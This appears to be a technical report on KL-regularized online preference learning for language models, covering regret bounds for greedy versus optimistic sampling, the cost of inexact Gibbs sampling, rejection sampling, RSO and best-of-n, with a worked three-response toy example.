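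The labels determine preference probabilities, and the slope of σ converts these into rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, that slope is at least σ(1)·(1 − σ(1)) ≈ 0.197. (Wu and colleagues divide a squared error by their lower bound on the slope once, where it should be twice. Their constant is therefore too small, but the rate is right.)

They also compare π′ with the current policy instead of averaging over past policies, and bound the error on each new comparison by its uncertainty given the earlier ones. The squared uncertainties add up to at most the eluder dimension d_E. This argument requires the current policy to be Gibbs, because the sum is over the uncertainties of the responses the learner actually draws.

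The table omits constants and a logarithmic factor, such as log(NT/δ), from every bound. In each row, d_E is the eluder dimension for that row's kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Greedy, Wu and colleagues | Greedy, Wang and colleagues | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rewards | Not treated | (1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T | (1/β)·d_E |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons | (1/β)·e^(2/β)·d_E | (1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T | (1/β)·d_E |
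| General preferences | [(1/β)·e^(3/β) + (1/β³)·e^(9/β)]·d_E | (1/β)·e^(3/β)·log T, or (1/β)·e^(1/β)·d_E | (1/β)·d_E |

The theorems in the main text of Wu and colleagues' paper have a single factor e^(1/β) for both kinds of comparison. The larger factors in the table come from the proofs in the appendix. At β = 0.25, e^(1/β) is 55, e^(2/β) is 2,981 and e^(9/β) is about 4 × 10^15.

The improvement for general preferences comes from another exact identity. The regret of a policy in this game is the amount by which its best-informed opponent can beat it. Wang and colleagues show that this regret equals β times the KL divergence from the policy to the opponent's best reply. The identity holds for any policy, because every policy ties with itself. The proof assumes an exact oracle only in a later step, where the learner plays the equilibrium of its fitted preference function.

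In their experiments, Wu and colleagues approximated that equilibrium by repeating the best-reply step, and they report that it converged for β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3. In the example where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a linear approximation near the equilibrium shows that the same iteration converges to it when β is above √3/6 ≈ 0.289 and moves away when β is below that. The earlier calculation used β = 0.25, which is below the threshold. Wu and colleagues tested only values above it, so their results are little evidence about whether the iteration converges for smaller β.

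### Greedy or optimistic

Greedy sampling has the smaller bound when e^(2/β)·log T is below the eluder dimension. For a million rounds, this requires an eluder dimension above about 100 at β = 1 and about 41,000 at β = 0.25. Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by the randomness of the base policy. Under a strong KL penalty, the learner's policy keeps enough of that randomness to explore without a bonus, but under a weak penalty it concentrates on whatever currently looks best. Optimistic sampling also has a bound of order √(d_E·T) that does not depend on β, while greedy sampling has no such bound.

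They tested this on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, running each algorithm for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds and values of β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at large and moderate β, but the optimistic algorithm did better at lower values. Wu and colleagues, using comparisons, six responses and β = 1, found that regret grew similarly under both approaches but was slightly higher for greedy sampling. The size of the bonus may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues set theirs by hand to small values, while a bonus as large as the proofs require can make an optimistic learner explore far more than a small problem needs. Both studies have few enough responses to list them all, so neither tests an inexact oracle.

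Nobody has shown that the factor e^(2/β) is necessary, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether any exponential factor is. The two-response example of Xie and colleagues suggests that some exponential dependence is real, because in that example online DPO, a close relative of greedy sampling, stays far from the optimum for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β.

### Sampling as the goal

In *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) study a learner that must sample from the Gibbs distribution of an unknown reward. They define its regret as the sum over rounds of β·KL(π_t‖π_opt), which equals the regularized regret by the KL identity. Their framework covers noisy numerical rewards and lets the set of available responses change from round to round.

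Their analysis starts from confidence bounds, a lower and an upper limit on the reward of each response given the data so far. Let w_t be the distance between the two limits at the response that the learner draws. For a learner that plays the Gibbs policy of *any* function between the limits, they prove that the expected regret is at most

(1/(2β))·e^(1/β)·E[Σ_t w_t²],

plus a term for the small chance that the limits are wrong. This covers greedy sampling whenever the estimate stays between the limits. If the learner plays the Gibbs policy of the upper limit, the factor e^(1/β) disappears.

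In the integral formula for greedy regret, Δ_t ≥ 0 because the learner uses an upper bound on the true reward. As s rises, π_s shifts probability toward responses with larger Δ_t, so the average of Δ_t² is greatest at s = 1, where π_s is the policy the learner plays. The proof can therefore use the learner's own draws directly, without a ratio between two policies.

A third algorithm draws a reward function from the learner's posterior and plays the Gibbs policy for that reward. Its bound on regret averaged over the prior also avoids the exponential factor. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh prove the same bounds for all of these algorithms with the divergence reversed, KL(π_opt‖π_t), which is large when the learner assigns low probability to responses that are likely under the optimal policy.

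Their theorems assume exact Gibbs sampling, and they list the error from approximate sampling and the computational cost as future work. The regret proofs of Wu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues also have no term for this error.

### Splitting the regret of an inexact round

Such a term is easy to add. The derivations in the rest of this section are this report's own, built on the results above. Let π̃_t be the policy that the learner actually plays when it aims for π̂_t. For every response,

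log(π̃_t/π_opt) = log(π̃_t/π̂_t) + log(π̂_t/π_opt).

Multiply by β and average under π̃_t. The left side becomes the regret of the round, and the first part on the right becomes β·KL(π̃_t‖π̂_t). The remaining part, β·log(π̂_t/π_opt), equals Δ_t minus a constant. Its average under π̂_t would be β·KL(π̂_t‖π_opt). Taking the average under π̃_t instead changes it by the difference in the mean of Δ_t, and the constant cancels. Therefore

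β·KL(π̃_t‖π_opt) = β·KL(π̃_t‖π̂_t) + β·KL(π̂_t‖π_opt) + (E_π̃ − E_π̂)[f̂_t − r].

The right-hand side has a term for the oracle error, a term for the learning error, and a cross term that is nonzero only when the learner makes both errors. Below, ε_t = KL(π̃_t‖π̂_t) is the oracle error.

Suppose the learner in the toy problem underestimates C as before, and half the time its sampler fails and returns a draw from the base policy. Its target policy is (0.549, 0.406, 0.045), but the learner plays about (0.725, 0.248, 0.028). The oracle error of 0.065 adds 0.016 to the regret, the learning error adds 0.041, and the cross term adds 0.009, for a total of 0.066. The cross term is positive because the faulty sampler makes C even less likely than the mistaken target does.

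The cross term can also be negative. If the faulty sampler happened to play π_opt, the oracle error would contribute 0.066 to the regret, the learning error would still contribute 0.041, and the cross term would contribute −0.107. The sum is zero, as it must be for the optimal policy.

### Bounding the cross term

Pinsker's inequality gives a direct bound on the cross term. The total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence, and the cross term is at most that distance times the range of Δ_t. Since Δ_t lies between −1 and 1, the cross term is at most √(2ε_t). In the toy example the range is only 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.090, ten times the actual value.

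The square root causes a worse problem because, if ε_t = 1/t, the Pinsker bounds add up to about 2.8·√T, and the regret bound would no longer be logarithmic. The argument uses only the fact that Δ_t is bounded, not that it shrinks as the learner collects data.

A chi-squared argument takes the shrinking into account. Define χ²(π̃‖π̂) = Σ_y (π̃(y) − π̂(y))²/π̂(y). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

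|cross term| ≤ √(χ²(π̃_t‖π̂_t)·Var_π̂(Δ_t)) ≤ (β/2)·χ²(π̃_t‖π̂_t) + (1/(2β))·Var_π̂(Δ_t).

In the toy example, the middle expression is 0.037. The variance on the right is the kind the greedy proof already bounds, and it falls as 1/t as long as the data remain informative. A chi-squared error of order 1/t therefore adds only order log T to the regret.

The chi-squared divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence and can be far larger, for instance when the sampler greatly overproduces a response that π̂_t almost never gives. For a sampler with a guarantee only in KL, a different inequality works. The Donsker-Varadhan formula bounds the mean of a function under π̃ by KL(π̃‖π̂) plus the logarithm of the function's exponential average under π̂. Applied to Δ_t minus its mean, which is at most 2, it gives

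cross term ≤ ε_t + 1.1·Var_π̂(Δ_t).

An oracle error of ε_t thus adds at most (1 + β)·ε_t to the round's regret, on top of terms that come from learning.

### The error budget

The table shows the direct regret term from oracle error, β·Σ ε_t, for several error schedules. The numerical column uses β = 0.25 and T = 1,000,000. At this β, the cross term can raise the total regret from oracle error to as much as five times the direct term, but it does not change the growth rate.

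| Oracle error in round t | Added regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, ε = 0.01 | βεT | 2,500 |
| 1/√t | about 2β√T | 500 |
| 1/t | about β·log T | 3.6 |
| 1/t² | at most 1.65·β | 0.41 |

A constant error therefore rules out logarithmic regret, because βε remains in every round even as the estimate approaches the true reward and the learning and cross terms vanish. This loss is not an artefact of the proof. In the toy problem, a learner with the exact reward but the sampler that fails half the time loses about 0.029 in every round.

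To keep the regret added directly by a constant error ε below log T, ε must be at most log T/(βT), or about 0.00006 for a million rounds at β = 0.25. An error schedule of 1/t allows crude sampling early, when the estimate is poor anyway, and requires accuracy only later. The amount of computation needed for that accuracy depends on the sampler.

### What the error does to the data

The budget above assumes that the learning error keeps shrinking. But an inexact sampler also changes the data the learner uses to estimate the reward, so even a small oracle error could greatly increase the regret.

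Suppose a sampler matches the learner's target in the toy problem except that it never returns C. Its oracle error is −log(1 − 0.045) ≈ 0.046, smaller than that of the sampler that fails half the time, and it directly adds only 0.012 to the regret. But if the learner receives numerical rewards only for its own draws, it never observes C, so the data never correct the estimate of 0.5. The regret stays at about 0.075 per round however long the learner continues.

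KL(π̃‖π̂) does not reflect this damage because it averages over the responses the sampler returns, and the sampler never returns C. The reverse divergence KL(π̂‖π̃) would be infinite. The greedy proof requires a minimum probability for each response. If every played policy gives each response at least κ times its base probability, the ratio factor e^(2/β) becomes e^(1/β)/κ. An exact Gibbs policy guarantees κ = e^(−1/β), which is 0.018 at β = 0.25. The sampler that fails half the time guarantees κ = 0.5, so it has a better worst-case guarantee on its data than the exact oracle, even though it loses more in each round.

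With comparisons, the learner can have a good minimum probability without that loss. In the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, y² always comes from the base policy, and only y¹ counts toward the regret. Suppose the two draws are independent given the prompt. Whatever policy produces y¹, the expected squared error on the reward difference is then

E[(Δ(y¹) − Δ(y²))²] = Var(Δ(y¹)) + Var(Δ(y²)) + (E[Δ(y¹)] − E[Δ(y²)])² ≥ Var_ref(Δ),

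where Var_ref is the variance under the base policy. The data therefore control Var_ref(Δ_t) even if the sampler for y¹ is arbitrarily bad. Each policy π_s in the integral formula gives a response at most e^(1/β) times its base probability, so Var_s(Δ_t) ≤ e^(1/β)·Var_ref(Δ_t). Combining this with the prediction-error lemma that Wang and colleagues prove for comparisons, and with the slope of σ, bounds the learning cost in round t by about

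(78/β)·e^(1/β)·log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).

For Bradley-Terry comparisons, this reduces the factor e^(2/β) in the published bounds to e^(1/β), from 2,981 to 55 at β = 0.25. The proof also no longer needs an exact oracle for data collection, because it requires exact draws only from the base policy, and a language model produces those by ordinary generation. In the toy problem, C still appears as y² about once in 100 rounds, even if the faulty main sampler never returns it. If y² also came from that sampler, no comparison would include C.

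### What the error does to the final policy

The policy a learner delivers at the end often matters more than its regret during training. The usual way to get this policy from a regret bound is to pick one of the T played policies at random, which gives an expected gap to the optimal value of Regret(T)/T. With a constant oracle error ε, that gap approaches βε instead of zero as the learner collects more labels.

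The learner can do better by returning the Gibbs policy of its last estimate. If its comparisons include draws from the base policy, the estimate improves whether or not the sampler for y¹ is accurate. The final gap then depends on the last learning error and the accuracy of the last sampler, and earlier oracle errors do not accumulate. A learner could sample crudely throughout training and incur linear regret, but still return a nearly optimal policy.

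The computation needed for accurate sampling at the end depends on the form of the final policy. If the learner trains a model to approximate π̂_T, it runs the optimization once, and the remaining error affects every response the model generates. If it instead delivers the base model with the fitted reward and a sampling procedure, it can reduce the error, but every later response requires extra computation.

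## Rejection sampling as a substitute

Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951, is the simplest way to draw from a Gibbs policy given only the base model and a fitted reward. The sampler generates a response from the base policy and keeps it with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Each attempt takes one generation and one evaluation of the reward estimate. Discarded responses use no labels, because raters see only those the sampler keeps.

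### Von Neumann's method

Let f be the learner's reward estimate. Rejection sampling needs an envelope, which is a number E at least as large as exp(f(x,y)/β) for every response y to the prompt x.

1. Draw y from the base policy.
2. Accept y with probability exp(f(x,y)/β)/E.
3. If y is rejected, start again with a fresh draw.

To see that accepted draws are exact, consider a single attempt. It produces y and accepts it with probability π_ref(y)·exp(f(y)/β)/E. Adding this up over all responses gives the overall acceptance rate, Z/E. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the probability of y among accepted draws,

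π_ref(y)·exp(f(y)/β)/Z = π_f(y).

The attempts are independent, so it makes no difference how many rejections came before.

In the toy problem with the true rewards and β = 0.25, the smallest valid envelope is e⁴ ≈ 54.6.

| Response | Base probability | Acceptance probability | Drawn and accepted | Share of accepted draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.0165 | 0.426 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.0122 | 0.315 |
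| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.259 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.0387 | 1 |

The sampler accepts about 3.9% of draws, so it needs 25.9 draws per sample on average. This average equals C_cov because, with the smallest valid envelope, the expected number of draws, E/Z, is the largest ratio of the Gibbs policy to the base policy.

The procedure uses neither Z nor the base policy's probabilities. If the estimate lies between 0 and 1, as the regret proofs assume, e^(1/β) is always a valid envelope. A learner that repeats the steps until it accepts a response then has no oracle error, so the greedy regret bounds of Wu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues hold as proved. The expected number of draws per response is at most e^(1/β).

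The number of draws per sample depends on the learner's target policy, which may not resemble π_opt. With the smallest valid envelope, the learner that underestimates C's reward as 0.5 needs 4.5 draws, while the optimistic learner with rewards of 0.05, 0.6 and 1.3 needs 46. If the only known upper bound on reward plus bonus is 2, the optimistic learner must use the envelope e⁸ and needs about 760 draws.

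### Setting the envelope

If the envelope E is too high, the sampler rejects more draws than necessary, but the distribution stays exact. If E is too low, the formula in step 2 exceeds 1 for some responses. The sampler can only accept these with probability 1, so it samples from the Gibbs policy of a capped reward, min(f, β·log E).

With E = e² in the toy problem, the cap is 0.5. The sampler treats C as if its reward were 0.5 and samples from the policy (0.549, 0.406, 0.045). The learner that underestimates C has the same policy and the same regret of 0.041. Here, though, the reward estimate is correct, and the envelope causes all of the regret. The sampler uses 4.5 draws per sample instead of 25.9.

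In practice, the right envelope is hard to know because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, and the highest available reward varies between prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same base probabilities but rewards of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The envelope e⁴ is still valid, but it requires 45 draws per sample, while the smallest valid envelope requires 6.1. If Z were known, one could set the envelope in proportion to it, since the smallest valid envelope is Z times the largest ratio.

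### SoftmaxSampler

Foster and colleagues estimate Z with draws from the base model and use the estimate to build the envelope. Their procedure, SoftmaxSampler, takes a reward function f, a prompt, a threshold M and a failure probability δ.

1. Set N = 4M·log(4/δ).
2. Draw N responses from the base policy and let Ẑ be the average of exp(f/β) over them.
3. Draw up to N fresh responses, one at a time. Accept each with probability exp(f/β)/(M·Ẑ), and return the first one accepted.
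4. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base policy.

The procedure makes at most 2N + 1 = 8M·log(4/δ) + 1 draws. A reward fitted to comparisons is determined only up to an additive constant, which does not affect the procedure because adding a constant to every reward multiplies exp(f/β) and Ẑ by the same factor.

Let C_f be the largest ratio of π_f to the base policy for the given prompt. Foster and colleagues prove that if M is at least 4C_f, the procedure succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, and that when it succeeds, its output is an exact draw from π_f. The procedure can fail in two ways, and they show that each has probability at most δ/2.

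The procedure can fail if the estimate Ẑ is far from Z or if all N draws in step 3 are rejected. With N draws, a concentration inequality places Ẑ between Z/4 and 2Z. The condition on M includes a factor of 4 so that the envelope M·Ẑ is still at least C_f·Z, the smallest valid value, when Ẑ is as low as Z/4. When Ẑ is as high as 2Z, the acceptance rate is still at least 1/(2M), so the probability that all N draws are rejected is at most exp(−N/(2M)) = (δ/4)², well below the allowed failure probability.

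An error in Ẑ within this range affects only the running time. Step 3 also needs fresh draws, because reusing the draws that produced Ẑ would make the acceptance probabilities depend on the responses being accepted or rejected.

In the toy problem, 4C_f is about 103. With δ = 0.01, N is about 2,480, and the total is limited to about 4,960 draws. A typical call makes 2,480 draws to estimate Z and then about 100 more before it accepts one. Von Neumann's method with a known envelope needed 26. Almost all of the extra draws go to the estimate, which is far more accurate than necessary, with a standard error of about 5% of Z.

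The procedure also needs a value for M, which requires an upper bound on C_f. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, M = 4e^(1/β) is always large enough, but using it gives up the saving that motivated the estimate. In SpannerSampling, the exploration algorithm that calls SoftmaxSampler, Foster and colleagues set M to 8e²·C_cov (about 59·C_cov), so running it requires a value for C_cov. If that value is much too small, the sampler caps the reward as above, without warning.

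Some algorithms need the probability ratio π_f(y)/π_ref(y) as well as the response. For these, Foster and colleagues provide a variant that also returns exp(f/β)/Ẑ as an estimate of the ratio. The error in Ẑ matters here, and estimating the logarithm of the ratio to within an error of a requires M of order C_f²/a². For a = 0.1 in the toy problem, M is in the tens of thousands, before including the constant and logarithmic factors.

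### From failure probability to oracle error

The regret analysis needs a bound on the KL divergence between the sampler's output distribution π̃ and the target π_f. For rewards between 0 and 1, Foster and colleagues prove that

KL(π̃‖π_f) ≤ 4·(1/β + log N)·δ.

The output is exact except with probability δ, so its total variation distance from the Gibbs distribution is at most δ. Bounding the KL divergence also requires a limit on how far π̃ can exceed the Gibbs probability of any response. The output is one of roughly N base draws, so π̃ gives no response more than about N times its base probability, and the base probability is at most e^(1/β) times the Gibbs probability. The logarithm of the largest possible ratio is therefore 1/β + log N, which is the factor in the bound.

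A more direct argument removes the log N. For any value of Ẑ, the sampler's output is a mixture of two policies: the Gibbs policy of a possibly capped reward, and the base policy in step 4. Each lies within a KL divergence of 1/β of π_f, because rewards span at most 1. A successful run contributes no divergence, and KL divergence is convex in its first argument. Hence

KL(π̃‖π_f) ≤ δ/β.

At β = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, the published bound is about 0.47 in the toy problem and the direct one is 0.04.

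To keep the regret logarithmic with an oracle error of 1/t in round t, δ must therefore be β/t. Rejection sampling then takes at most 8M·log(4t/β) + 1 draws in that round. In the toy problem, this bound is about 6,100 in round 100 and 13,700 in round one million, so it only slightly more than doubles as the oracle error shrinks by a factor of ten thousand. SpannerSampling instead sets δ in every exploration round to one over the number of those rounds, so failures add at most 1 directly to the regret over the whole run.

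When the learner collects data, the sampler returns an exact draw from the Gibbs policy π_f with probability at least 1 − δ, so each response y has probability at least (1 − δ)·π_f(y). The greedy proof can therefore still bound the reward error under the current policy by the error under past policies, with a factor only slightly larger than before.

When a valid envelope is known, von Neumann's method with a limit on the number of attempts takes even less computation. If the sampler stops after n rejections and returns a base draw, this fallback happens with probability (1 − Z/E)^n. In round one million of the toy problem, reaching δ = β/t requires a limit of 386 draws, but the average number of draws is still 26.

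### How few draws can suffice

Everything above relies on a bound on the largest probability ratio. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study what is possible when only an average of the ratio is bounded. A sampler receives n draws from the base policy and can use any rule to return one of them, but the distribution of its output must be within total variation distance ε of a target π. The target is known, and the only difficulty is the limited number of draws.

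They measure how far π is from the base policy by an f-divergence, D_g = E_ref[g(π(y)/π_ref(y))], where g is a convex function with g(1) = g′(1) = 0. (They call the function f, which here stands for a reward.) Choosing g(u) = u·log u − u + 1 gives the KL divergence, and g(u) = (u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. If g′ is unbounded, then

n ≥ (2/(1 − ε))·log(2/ε)·(g′)⁻¹(4·D_g/ε)

draws are enough, provided n is at least 2. Up to constants and logarithms, this is D_g/ε draws for the chi-squared divergence. For the KL divergence the dependence is exponential in D_g/ε, because g′ is then a logarithm.

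The sampler that achieves this bound discards every response whose ratio exceeds some level and runs von Neumann's method on the rest. A bound on D_g limits the probability that π assigns to the discarded responses.

For online learning, capping the reward may be a better way to save draws. In the toy problem, the deleting sampler drops C and returns (0.575, 0.425, 0) at 4.7 draws per sample, with regret 0.075. The capped sampler above uses slightly fewer draws and has regret 0.041. It also occasionally returns C, so the learner can keep collecting data about C.

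The matching lower bound uses a set of responses that has probability ε/n under the base policy and 2ε under the target. The chance that any of n draws falls in the set is at most ε, so every selection rule returns a response from the set with probability at least ε below the target's. Block and Polyanskiy use such pairs of policies to prove that, for any ε up to 1/4 and all but very small divergences D, some target with D_g ≤ D requires at least ½·(g′)⁻¹(D/(2ε)) draws. With a KL divergence of 1 and ε = 0.05, that is about 11,000 draws. The hard target in this case is the Gibbs policy of a reward between 0 and 1 when β is slightly below 0.1, so the usual assumptions of the regret proofs do not exclude it.

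The hard pair in that theorem changes with n. Under a mild growth condition on g, a second theorem gives a single pair for which nearly the same bound holds at every large n. When g′ is bounded, as it is for total variation distance, there are targets that no selection rule can approximate to better than a fixed accuracy, however many draws it is given.

These are worst-case results and can be very loose for a particular policy. For ε = 0.1 in the toy problem, the upper bound is about 940 draws based on the chi-squared divergence and 6 × 10^16 based on the KL divergence. Von Neumann's method reaches that accuracy when stopped after 40 draws.

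One step in the lower-bound proof is more useful for individual cases. A selection rule can return y only if it has drawn y, so its output distribution satisfies π̃(y) ≤ n·π_ref(y). With ten draws in the toy problem, C's probability is at most 0.10, compared with 0.259 under the Gibbs policy, so every rule is at least 0.159 from the Gibbs policy in total variation. The inequality also holds for a random number of draws, with n replaced by the average. An exact sampler that selects from base draws therefore needs at least C_f draws on average. Von Neumann's method achieves this minimum with the smallest valid envelope.

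The same inequality implies that KL(π̃‖π_ref) is at most log n. Xiong and colleagues mention published work in which the KL divergence from the initial checkpoint can exceed 25 during PPO training. Reaching that divergence by selection would take at least e^25, or about 70 billion, draws per response. Avoiding this limit requires changing the model itself or intervening before a response is finished.

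### When nearly every draw is rejected

Xiong and colleagues encountered this problem while studying rejection sampling optimization (RSO), a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues. RSO fits a reward model to existing comparisons and uses rejection sampling to draw responses approximately from that model's Gibbs policy. It then labels the responses with the reward model and trains on them with DPO.

If R is the highest reward available for a prompt, the acceptance rate with the smallest valid envelope is

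Z/exp(R/β) = exp(−(R − β·log Z)/β).

Xiong and colleagues describe R − β·log Z as the gap between the average response and the best one. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the acceptance rate is e^(−10), which they give as 0.00004, so the sampler would need about 22,000 candidates for each response it accepted.

The average here is exponential and gives extra weight to high rewards, so the ordinary average can be a badly misleading guide to the acceptance rate. At β = 0.1 in the toy problem, the ordinary average reward is 0.945 below the best, which would give an acceptance rate of 0.00008. The true rate is about 1.1%. It cannot fall below 1%, the base probability of the best response, because the sampler always accepts that response. A rate of 0.00004 means the base policy produces responses with rewards near the maximum at most about once in 22,000 draws.

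Instead of sampling for that long, implementations of RSO usually fix both the number of candidates and the number to accept, for example two out of eight, according to Xiong and colleagues. The sampler must then return responses even when an exact one would have rejected all eight. By the inequality above, each response has at most eight times its base probability, so the sampling distribution's KL divergence from the base policy is at most log 8 ≈ 2.1. In the toy problem at β = 0.25, eight candidates include C only 7.7% of the time, so C's share of the returned responses cannot reach the required 25.9%. The accepted responses are therefore not draws from the Gibbs policy, although they are closer to it than ordinary base draws.

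Xiong and colleagues warn that training on such samples can do worse than the original DPO. But inexact sampling does less damage in RSO than in a direct oracle call. The Gibbs policy minimizes the DPO loss under any sampling distribution that covers all the responses, provided the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy class is rich enough. The sampling distribution mainly affects how many pairs training needs.

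### Rejection sampling in several steps

To raise the acceptance rate, Xiong and colleagues propose to approach the target gradually. They choose a decreasing sequence of KL coefficients β₁ > β₂ > … > β_K = β and sample from the Gibbs policy at each, using the previous one as the proposal. The acceptance probability in step i is

exp((1/β_i − 1/β_(i−1))·(r(x,y) − R)),

with 1/β₀ = 0 for the base policy. In their example, eleven equal steps in 1/β give an average acceptance rate of about 0.40 per step instead of 0.00004 overall.

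In the toy problem, four steps take 1/β from 0 to 4.

| Step in 1/β | Acceptance rate | Proposals per accepted draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.396 | 2.53 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.417 | 2.40 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.454 | 2.20 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.516 | 1.94 |

Each step's acceptance rate is far above 3.9%, but every proposal in the last step is an accepted draw from the previous step, which took 2.20 proposals to produce, and so on back to the base policy. The total is 2.53 × 2.40 × 2.20 × 1.94 ≈ 25.9 base draws, the same as for direct rejection sampling.

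The product of the acceptance rates is the same for any path. If Z_i is the normalizing constant at β_i, the acceptance rate in step i is Z_i/Z_(i−1) times exp(−(1/β_i − 1/β_(i−1))·R). Multiplying the rates cancels the intermediate constants and leaves Z/exp(R/β). The exponential improvement that Xiong and colleagues describe therefore holds for each step, but it does not by itself reduce the total number of responses that must be generated.

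The scheme does save computation if the learner trains a model on each intermediate distribution, because the model can then produce proposals by ordinary generation. The draws needed at each step then add up instead of multiplying. One pass through the four steps of the toy problem takes about 9 draws, and one pass through the eleven-step example takes about 27 instead of 22,000. These totals exclude training, which needs many accepted responses at every step.

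The next round of rejection sampling does not remove approximation error from training. If a trained proposal gives a response half its proper weight relative to the others, the error persists in the final distribution. In the toy problem, such an error on C lowers its final probability from 0.259 to 0.149. If the proposal never produces C, no later step can recover it. Because a language model's probability for each response can be computed, the sampler could correct the error by accepting responses in proportion to π_ref·exp(r/β_i) divided by the proposal's probability. It would then need an envelope for this new ratio, which grows without bound as the model's probability of a good response approaches zero.

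### The RSO experiment

Xiong and colleagues also tested both versions of RSO in the experiment that compared their iterative method with offline DPO. The model was small by present standards, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. The offline data were about 77,000 pairs of responses to prompts from a dataset of helpful dialogues, and the KL coefficient in the learning target was 0.1. The reward model that labeled the pairs also scored the final models (the "gold reward"). RSO and the multi-step version received no further gold labels, so they used a learned reward model for their new responses.

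The table gives average gold rewards relative to the initial model, on 5,000 held-out prompts from the same dataset and 5,000 from a different one.

| Method | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on preferred responses | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 |

Multi-step RSO also had a higher reward than RSO at every KL divergence plotted, so its advantage did not come simply from moving further from the initial model. Longer responses don't explain the advantage either, since its responses averaged 240 tokens, compared with 241 for DPO and 275 for RSO.

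The experiment is a weak test of the sampling argument, though. The multi-step version lowered the KL coefficient β from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.1, accepting two of eight candidates each time. This means 1/β went from 0 to 2, 3.3 and then 10, so the last step covered two thirds of the distance. With a reward gap of 1, exact rejection sampling over that step could have an acceptance rate as low as 0.001, whereas the theory guarantees at least 0.37 for well-chosen steps. The listed settings also include a separate "rejection sampling coefficient", 0.5 for RSO and 3 for the multi-step version. If it replaces β in the acceptance rule, both samplers targeted distributions much less tilted toward high reward than the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1.

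Nobody measured how close the accepted responses were to any Gibbs policy. The multi-step method also generated and labeled new responses with an updated model in each of three rounds, and that alone could explain its advantage.

The difference between multi-step RSO and DPO was smaller under an independent judge, GPT-4, than under the gold reward. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred multi-step RSO 37 times and DPO 24 times, with 39 ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Plain RSO won 36 comparisons with DPO and lost 30.

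## Best-of-n and soft best-of-n as substitutes

Best-of-n fixes the number of draws in advance, whereas rejection sampling takes an unpredictable number. It draws n responses from the base policy, scores each with the reward estimate f, and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no envelope, normalizing constant or value for β. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2024) notes that best-of-n often does as well as KL-regularized reinforcement learning, or better, in comparisons of win rate against KL divergence. However, it only approximates an exact draw from the Gibbs policy, and increasing n does not remove the error.

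### The output distribution

Let F(y) be the probability that a base draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y exactly when all n draws do, which happens with probability F(y)^n. If no two responses have the same score, subtracting the probability that every draw scores strictly lower gives the output distribution:

π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

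In the toy problem, best-of-n returns A with probability 0.9^n, B with probability 0.99^n − 0.9^n, and C with probability 1 − 0.99^n. For n = 7, these probabilities are 0.478, 0.454, and 0.068.

Many papers state that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are so many responses that each has negligible probability, and let u be the fraction of base draws that score no higher than the response returned. Under the base policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n it is the largest of n uniform draws, which has density n·u^(n−1), so the divergence is

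∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

In a real response set, each response corresponds to an interval of u. Merging the values in each interval into one outcome cannot increase the KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound in general.

The formula is a loose upper bound when the best response is fairly common. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, with two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. If no response has probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n² is small compared with 1/δ. Long, varied answers may satisfy this condition, but short factual ones do not. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n ≈ 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" with a 9-billion-parameter model. Published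 plots that use the formula therefore make best-of-n look further from the base policy than it is.

### Ranks instead of rewards

The output distribution of best-of-n depends on the scores only through their order, while a Gibbs policy depends on their sizes. The table gives the best-of-n policy in the toy problem with the true rewards and β = 0.25. The regret per round is β·KL(π_n‖π_opt), by the KL identity.

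| n | A | B | C | KL from base | log n − (n − 1)/n | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.361 | 0.049 | 0.329 | 0.809 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.454 | 0.068 | 0.562 | 1.089 | 0.032 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.697 | 0.260 | 2.147 | 2.435 | 0.114 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 3.144 | 3.615 | 0.156 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.605 | Unbounded | 0.338 |

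The target Gibbs policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. Best-of-8 gives A about the right probability, but C reaches its target only at n = 30, where B has more than twice its target probability and A's is close to zero. Best-of-7 multiplies the base probability of B by 5.0 and that of C by 6.8, whereas the Gibbs policy multiplies them by 3.5 and 25.9. As n grows beyond 30, C's probability exceeds its target and approaches 1.

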